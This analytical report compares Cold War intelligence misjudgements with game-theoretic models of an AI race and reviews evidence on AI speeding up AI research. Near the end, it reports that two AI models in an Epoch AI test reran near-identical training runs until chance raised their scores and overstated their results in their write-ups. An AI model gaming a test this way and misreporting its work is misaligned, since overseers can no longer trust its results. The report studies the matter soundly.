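| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The 1961 figures come from the State Department Office of the Historian's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a National Intelligence Estimate, which pools the judgement of the American agencies. By this measure, the CIA's forecast had been six to fifteen times too high and even the Army and Navy's had been at least double the true number, and the missile gap actually favoured the United States.

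In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, Bird and Bird blame the agencies' misjudgment of Soviet missiles on Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet tests. The agencies had also misjudged a Soviet decision. By 1961 they thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and press on with a smaller successor.

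Several parties gained from the error. It made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, look strong until the new estimate corrected it, just as a crisis over Berlin was nearing its peak. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in the 1960 presidential election. The Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, and it gave the highest figures both before and after the satellite evidence. The photographs did leave room for honest disagreement, because the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

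The alarm of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The correction gave officials grounds to rethink what to buy, but it did not reverse the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The mistaken belief cannot explain all of these missiles, since they had other justifications and the Soviet force eventually grew. A later estimate in the State Department Office of the Historian's collection put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Part of that growth may have been a response to the American build-up. The 1961 estimate had predicted that the growing number of protected American missile sites would increasingly affect Soviet goals.

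### Soviet germ weapons

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final wording of a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme.

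Some Soviet officials apparently thought the Americans were cheating too. The Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, believe this led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. American deception had encouraged the mistake. In the late 1960s the US government ran a covert campaign of false hints that it had a clandestine germ weapons programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. Moscow therefore had secret reports that contradicted the public American announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

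It is unclear how much the belief mattered. The Soviet programme was decades old by 1969, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the deception may have reinforced an existing suspicion. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records, and people who worked on a banned programme have a motive to say they thought the other side had one too. The Soviet government had also been making up charges of American germ warfare since 1949, which makes it harder to tell what its officials believed. If Soviet leaders wanted these weapons whatever the Americans did, the false belief may have changed the size of the programme but not the decision to have one.

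The treaty did not provide for inspections, so the suspicion could last. Soviet specialists toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. One of them, Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that the visit convinced him the Americans had ended theirs. The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet programme. Twenty years later, Leitenberg and Zilinskas still found the situation in the former Soviet Union "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

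### The first Soviet atomic test

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, and its forecasts became more precise but less accurate, as the CIA historian Steury (2005) notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

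Analysts misjudged the Soviet nuclear programme in large part because they assumed that a shortage of good uranium ore put a firm limit on it. Prewar geological surveys had suggested such a shortage, but the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that were good enough, though poorer than North American ones.

The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. The best of it came from a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. So much calcium of that purity could only be for making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts accepted that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they objected that the estimated ore reserves could not support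 such a project, and concluded that the programme was going badly rather than that the estimate was wrong.

Houghton puts more weight on contempt for Soviet science and industry. American leaders thought they had years to spare, so they let the wartime intelligence organisation that had tracked Germany fall apart and were slow to rebuild it. Poor intelligence then produced more reassuring estimates, which made better intelligence seem less urgent. The responsible CIA office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

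Americans learned that they had underestimated the Soviet programme after 3 September 1949, when a US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris from the test. Yet many kept their low opinion of Soviet science and credited the bomb to spies, captured German scientists or a disregard for safety. Some of these explanations had substance. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed secrets to Moscow, and Steury counts espionage among the Soviet advantages that analysts overlooked when they modelled the Soviet timetable on the American one. Houghton replies that stolen information could not have replaced capable Soviet scientists. The test also set off the American argument about a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, so correcting the misjudgement speeded up the race.

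### How much can these cases tell us?

The United States overrated Germany and, within a few years, underrated the Soviet Union, with many of the same people making the estimates. Fear alone cannot explain errors in both directions, and Houghton traces them to the reputation of each country's scientists. Jervis's view that states exaggerate hostility more often than they miss it is about motives, whereas the bomb and missile estimates were largely about a rival's progress. When a state judges a rival's progress, its prejudices can make it complacent as well as afraid.

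Secrecy sustained both kinds of error by hiding Soviet strength in 1949 and Soviet weakness in 1960. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Moscow had wanted to keep the 1949 test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles later gave them that reason. Even announcing the truth did not always correct a rival's error, as the American germ weapons programme showed.

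In Plous's perceptual dilemma, correct information could end the race. None of these cases is a clean test of that idea, least of all the German one, since mutual restraint was hardly possible in the middle of a world war. They do suggest that timing matters, because a correction removes only the reasons for racing that rested on the mistake. By the time the Strasbourg papers turned up, the war with Japan gave the United States another reason to continue the Manhattan Project, and by September 1961 several American missile programmes had been under way for years.

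We can't tell from these cases how often governments misjudge their rivals, because failures are more memorable than accurate estimates. Some errors may also never be discovered, since a government that overrates a rival won't always get to read its papers. The agencies that made these mistakes also got a good deal right. During the war, American intelligence correctly dismissed the danger of a Japanese atomic bomb, reasoning that Japan lacked the uranium, industry and physicists to build one. The estimate that ended belief in the missile gap also confirmed an earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The CIA office that failed to predict the 1949 test had consistently advised that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury writes that later research has vindicated that advice, but the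 CIA abolished the office in late 1950, and its critics' main specific complaint was that it had failed to predict the bomb.

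## For which payoffs is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether T exceeds R. Several recent models derive these payoffs from a few quantities, such as the value of the prize and the harm from a catastrophe, so a reader can calculate how great the danger must be before racing is no longer worthwhile. This threshold differs between models, largely because they define restraint differently.

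### When restraint means going slower

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. It assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, and that each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and racing, which is faster but neglects safety. The country that develops AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, its benefit from adopting its rival's AGI. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the cautious country develops it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either races, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents dangers such as losing control of the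 AI or a conflict between great powers.

The four payoffs are then

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − *c*

S = *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c*.

Racing against a cautious rival pays if T exceeds R, which happens when

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

Racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) by racing. If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

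Let A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the game changes when *c* passes 1.6.

| Cost of rushing | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

Mutual restraint causes no loss in this model. If careful development is also somewhat dangerous, *c* should measure only the extra danger from rushing. Someone who thinks AGI is about equally dangerous at any speed will therefore put *c* near zero.

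Racing remains the better response to a rival that races, however large *c* is. If the rival races, a country loses *c* whether or not it races too, so *c* lowers P and S equally and the gap between them stays at 1.6. A country would therefore still want to race even if it expected its rival's haste to end in disaster.

Crossing the threshold does not make restraint easy. With these payoffs, the earlier condition on *q*, the chance that the rival holds back, becomes *q* > 1.6/*c*. At *c* = 1.7 a country must be 94 percent sure that its rival will hold back, so in practice it is hardly better off than in a prisoner's dilemma. The required confidence falls to 53 percent at *c* = 3 and 10 percent at *c* = 16.

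A smaller prize for coming first, like a greater danger, can turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the winner had to share its gains, so that A fell to 8 and B rose to 4, the threshold would drop from 1.6 to 0.8. A cost of 1 would then be enough for a stag hunt, even though the total value of AGI would be the same.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and that if one cheats, both race from then on. Suppose too that their income from AI in the meantime is the same whatever they do. A cheat gains its 1.6 only if AGI arrives in the very round in which it cheats, because after that the rival is racing as well. Restraint can therefore last if

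*c* > (1 − *p*) × 1.6.

With *c* = 1, which gives a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, this holds whenever *p* is above 0.375. Two countries that expect AGI to take many rounds can thus escape the dilemma without a change in the payoffs. But the threat works only if each can see what the other is doing. Restraint also becomes harder to sustain if racing brings in more income along the way.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeated play, preemptive strikes and the arrival of destabilising "wonder weapons" each make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time, which again lower the payoff from racing.

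### When restraint means not building

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher treats restraint as a halt. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens, so R is 0. Winning the race with the AI under control is worth W, and losing to a rival whose AI is under control is worth −W. Whoever wins, there is a chance *d* that the winner loses control of its AI. This outcome, which the post calls doom, is worth D to both sides, where D is a negative number. If both build, each wins half the time, so the gains and losses from winning cancel out. The other payoffs are

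T = (1 − *d*)W + *d*D

P = *d*D

S = −(1 − *d*)W + *d*D.

Building alone is worse than a mutual halt when T is below zero, that is, when

*d* > W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt only when the chance of doom exceeds 50 percent. This threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post partly answered Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, he is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Most people would consider doom far worse, since it may mean human extinction.

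The threshold does not depend on the value of losing, even though Ash's main fear was that a rival would build in secret and win. We find the threshold by comparing T, the payoff from building alone, with R, the payoff when both players halt. If a player builds alone, it wins or everyone is doomed. If both halt, nobody wins. A player can lose only when its rival builds, so the value of losing affects only S and P.

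The payoff for losing affects how much a player must trust its rival before halting. Let W = 10, D = −90 and *d* = 0.2. Then T is −10 and R is 0, so the race is a stag hunt. If losing is worth −10, a player should halt if it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is as bad as doom, at −90, the player must be more than 80 percent sure.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, which game the countries are in also depends on how bad it is to lose. If both countries hold back, they still develop AGI, and one of them still comes second. A country can reduce its risk of coming second by racing alone, and it gains more from doing so the worse second place is. Two people can therefore disagree about whether fear of losing creates a prisoner's dilemma if one pictures restraint as a halt and the other as slower work, and each can be right about the kind of restraint they have in mind.

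The post assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, which matters when the risk is low. If losing instead had a payoff of zero, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, then with W = 10 and D = −90 both sides would prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt whenever *d* was below about 5 percent. They would then be in a deadlock.

### When holding back alone can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with five quantities to describe a race in which it can be worth holding back even though the rival does not.

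| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | how far the frontrunner leads the laggard in capability, with 0 for parity |
| σ | technological uncertainty; the higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins |
| W | the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1 |
| *s* | the chance that a state's superintelligence is safe if that state wins |

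A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W has a different meaning in the LessWrong post. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. A state that holds back has *s* = 1. For a state that races, Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 0.85, a 15 percent risk that they base on surveys of AI researchers.

Let λ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. For the frontrunner, λ = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), and the laggard's chance is 1 minus that. Let *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety. A state that races while its rival holds back multiplies its odds of winning by e^*b*. Restraint is then the better answer to restraint if

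C ≥ (W / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × λ − 1,

and it is the better answer even to a racing rival if

C ≥ (*s*W / (1 − *s*)) × (e^*b* − 1) × λ − 1.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The lower one applies when the rival is cautious. Racing then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 percentage points, to 69.5 percent, but the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 12.3 percent. The extra danger outweighs the extra chance of a safe win if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

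Restraint helps a state much less if its rival is racing. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent, because the reckless rival will probably win, and it lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 percent to 18.2 percent. Giving up about 24.3 percentage points in the chance of a safe win to remove about 2.74 points of catastrophe risk makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

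| Harm from catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | race whatever the rival does |
| C = 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.19 | do what the rival does |
| C = 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | hold back whatever the rival does |

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by which choices are stable. In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race. In Trust, a stag hunt, both racing and both holding back are stable. In Safe Harmony, both hold back. In Subversion, the frontrunner holds back and the laggard races.

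Subversion requires a gap between the frontrunner and the laggard. With Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice, so it has little to gain from racing. By the formulas above, it holds back whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone, so it keeps racing until C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner holds back, which gives the laggard a better chance of winning by racing.

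Besides the prisoner's dilemma, preemption includes cases in which only the laggard would race against a cautious rival, and the frontrunner races because it knows this. Such a frontrunner wants the laggard to hold back and would not race if it did.

Both thresholds fall when a state gains less from racing. If σ doubles to 0.2, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 but the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. These figures aren't comparable with the ninefold or 99-fold ratios in the LessWrong post, because zero there stands for a world in which nobody builds, while here, with W = 1, it stands for losing.

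A country can gain by holding back alone in Roussel and colleagues' model, but never in Abraham and colleagues', because the models differ in who causes the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues subtract *c* from both countries' payoffs if either races, so a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a cautious state prevents the catastrophe if it wins. Abraham and colleagues mention, as a possible extension, that two racers might create more danger than one. With the numbers used earlier, a country would gain by holding back alone in their model too if the second racer added more than 1.6 to the loss.

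The LessWrong post's author adds in the comments that if a misaligned AI could destroy everyone even when the loser built it, every additional builder would add danger, and restraint could be best whatever the rival did. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good for a selfish player, and so does not think AI is clearly an arms race.

But Roussel and colleagues describe restraint as a moratorium, and their case for lone restraint depends on a state having an 18 percent chance of winning while it observes the moratorium. A state that had really stopped would not win, and if that chance is zero, holding back alone is never worthwhile in their model either. They show instead that careful development can be worthwhile against a reckless rival if the careful side has some chance of finishing first and a catastrophe would be bad enough.

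### Do the arguments for racing imply a stag hunt?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions made by advocates of racing also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

If the premises are true, a rival will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would give a decisive advantage, because rivals would otherwise keep up, and states are most likely to lose control during rapid progress. Even an AI that stayed under control would give the few people in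 charge of it enormous power over their own country. So each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and the game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

By this argument, AI powerful enough to dominate the world is also powerful enough to be very dangerous, but that doesn't establish that the danger is large enough to change the game. In the LessWrong formula, multiplying both W and |D| by ten leaves the threshold for *d* unchanged. A more powerful technology changes the game only if it makes losing control more likely, or makes doom worse by a larger factor than it makes winning better. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect a higher *d* when they connect decisive advantage with rapid progress, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

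Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their illustrative payoffs, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, so a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. But in another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it does not build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. They agree that a state concerned with its own survival would build in this case. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

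The two figures differ so much because of S, the payoff for being left behind. It is only slightly worse than a mutual race in the table of payoffs, but as bad as losing control of a superintelligence in the example. The premise that survival comes first fits the example better, since a state at its rival's mercy has lost nearly everything it cares about. So the premises for racing may well produce a stag hunt, but probably one in which cooperation requires a great deal of trust.

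Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a stag hunt by revising the advocates' payoffs in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a mutual race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Count what cooperation and deterrence would add | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

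They lower P, the payoff when both sides race, because racing raises several separate risks, including nuclear war, and leaves less time for safety research and for laws and institutions to adapt. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because T still exceeds R.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The rival could stay close behind by stealing the leader's models, for instance, or could sabotage its data centres. This makes T equal to R, the payoff when both hold back, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a player with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

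Only raising R from 3 to 5 produces a stag hunt. They justify the increase by arguing that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks of AI, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. The numbers are intended only to rank the outcomes, but they could have reached a stag hunt more directly by lowering T, since most of the dangers they list would also threaten a state that raced alone. In the other models, this danger lowers T and so turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

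Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic to treat a rival as certain to race, because a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They do not say whether a state should race if its rival were certain to do so.

### Who is in a prisoner's dilemma after all?

A leader who thinks catastrophe unlikely, or does not mind it much, can do better by racing when a rival holds back. Suppose two leaders use the LessWrong formula. One thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good but puts its probability at 2 percent, below the threshold of 10 percent. The other puts the probability at 20 percent but thinks doom is only twice as bad as winning is good, which sets the threshold at 33 percent. Both see a prisoner's dilemma, the first because they think doom is unlikely and the second largely because they mind it less.

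A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that an ageing leader might have such aims because getting superintelligence soon could make the difference between dying and living for a very long time. That would raise W for the leader without raising it for the country. The post's author doubted that most people in government think this way, but said the heads of AI companies might.

The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be unstable because a state could break out of it too easily. This is mainly a reason to expect a low *q*. But it can also lower R, if even an honest pause would eventually end and leave the state exposed. In that case, unlike when restraint lasts, the threshold depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose again that W = 10, D = −90 and *d* = 0.2, so that T is −10, and that losing is worth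 −30. If a mutual pause lasts, R is 0 and the state should prefer it to racing alone. If the pause leaves a 40 percent chance that the rival will dominate later, R falls to −12 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The economist David Tan makes a more sweeping objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Tan argues that once a race is under way, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone does not deter anyone from deploying. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. Waiting does not protect a player from catastrophe, because its rival will deploy and may cause one anyway. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore part of the payoff from both waiting and deploying, so it cancels out when the player compares them.

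The result is what Tan calls a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though each expects a net loss. A greater potential catastrophe widens this region because it makes deployment a net loss in more cases without changing the players' reasons to hurry. Tan doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race, since the winner would still take all. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the prize. Sharing would work much as it did in the earlier example, where it cut the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

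Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, who model countries choosing before the race has begun. But the same cancellation occurs in their model. When the rival races, *c* lowers P and S equally, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. It matters only when the rival holds back, because then a country that races creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, which rules out that case. The main difference between the two models is therefore whether a rival already at full speed would slow down if others did, which can't be determined by algebra.

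Even when a player compares racing with holding back against a rival who races, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out exactly only if the player's own restraint has no effect on the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 3 percentage points, so the prospect of a large enough catastrophe would deter a player from racing.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

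All of these results depend on what the players believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the benefits and risks alike. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity, although they accept that states act on their perception of it. Both teams leave cases where the players' beliefs differ to future work.

Let A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3 as before. A confident country estimates *c* at 1, a worried country estimates it at 3, and each knows the other's estimate. If its rival holds back, the confident country expects 6.6 from racing and 6 from holding back. If its rival races, it expects 5 from racing and 3.4 from holding back. It therefore races whatever its rival does. The worried country would hold back if its rival did, because it expects 6 from mutual restraint and 4.6 from racing alone. But it knows that its rival will race, so it races too, expecting 3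 from racing and 1.4 from holding back.

If *c* is really 3, one side's mistake is enough to cause the race. Both countries get 3 when they could have had 6, even though the actual payoffs of both are those of a stag hunt. A promise by the worried country to hold back would achieve nothing, since the confident one would race even if it believed the promise. Evidence about the danger could help if the confident country accepted it. Even then, each country would hold back only if it were at least 53 percent sure that the other would too.

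If *c* is really 1, the worried country is wrong, but its error doesn't change the outcome. It races because its rival does, and it would have raced anyway with accurate beliefs. So an underestimate of *c* by one country can start a race that both could have avoided, but an overestimate can stop a race that the payoffs favour only if both countries share it. Two countries that put *c* at 3 when it was really 1 could hold back and get 6 each, whereas countries that knew the true value would race and get 5 each.

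Two countries can end up racing because they are wrong about each other's beliefs, even if both are right about the danger. Suppose both correctly put *c* at 3, but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to race regardless, so both race. This has the structure of Plous's perceptual dilemma, except that each country only has to think its rival complacent, not greedy.

Experience may not correct a mistaken estimate of *c*. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries pay the cost only when AGI arrives, so a country that underestimates it can race for many rounds without seeing evidence against its belief. An accident before then might help. If it raised the confident country's estimate from 1 to 2, that country would no longer want to race against a cautious rival. This conclusion is more hopeful than Tan's about smaller disasters, but it holds only if the rival is willing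 to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues argue that estimates of the danger are already rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023. In this example, a rise in concern would matter only if it reached the confident country. The polls they cite are of Americans, and are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing, or even in Washington, expect from a race.

Countries can also agree about *c* and still disagree about which game they are in. Suppose two countries both put *c* at 1.5. If one thinks a lone cautious side would come first 30 percent of the time, it puts the gain from racing at 1.6 and sees a prisoner's dilemma. If the other thinks a lone cautious side would come first 40 percent of the time, it puts the gain at 0.8 and sees a stag hunt. Countries can also see different games because they disagree about the size of the prize.

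The closer the actual payoffs are to the turning point, the smaller the error needed to mislead a country. If the gain from racing is 1.6 and *c* is really 1.7, a country that underestimates the danger by a tenth will wrongly conclude that it should race against a cautious rival. If *c* is really 16, it would have to underestimate the danger by more than a factor of ten to make the same mistake.

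## How big are the prize for coming first and the danger of rushing?

Whether it is worth racing against a cautious rival depends largely on how much better it is to finish first than second, and on how much danger rushing adds. Nobody can measure either before the race ends, but there is early evidence about both.

### How a small lead could become dominance

The largest possible prize is a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the usual argument for expecting one, which they summarise first. Many AGI systems working together would speed up science and economic growth, and a country with far better technology and a far larger economy could build a far stronger military. AGI would also speed up AI research, so each generation of AI would help build a better one sooner, which is called an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it slightly before its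 rival might pull far ahead.

For the leader to gain a decisive advantage, AI must greatly speed up its own development, and the leader must pull away faster than its rivals can copy it. The leader must also turn its better AI into weapons before they catch up, and those weapons must work against a country with nuclear missiles. If each of these four conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of a decisive advantage is about 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the prize.

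The required lead may also be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI at a hypothetical level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Self-improvement could widen such a gap even if the rival never fell further behind in time. If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrank to three months for both, the same six-month lead would make the leader four times as capable.

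### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research its own AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

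To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic's own product was rating its own contribution.

Claude's 26 percent share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude helps with much of the other 74 percent too, so the real figure could be higher. But leads would compound dramatically only if AI also sped up the slowest parts of research.

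*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

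The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training technique that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced better scores,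 and their write-ups overstated the results.

Newer models that probably already knew the human method still could not match it, so carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, it suggests a lab in October 2026 could not yet extend its lead by handing all its research to its AI. Anthropic's figures suggest this could change quickly.

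### Do leads grow or leak away?

Advances in AI have so far tended to spread to competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But as Arbel and Tokson point out, competitors could tell from the release itself that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Competitors can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

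A state could also steal the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get one to level 4 or 5.

AI progress can make imitation easier too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Anthropic presents this as progress towards original research, but the same skill could help a follower catch up.

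But a leader could reduce these leaks by keeping its best model for its own research, because distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic evidently thinks that leaks matter and that secrecy can reduce them, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

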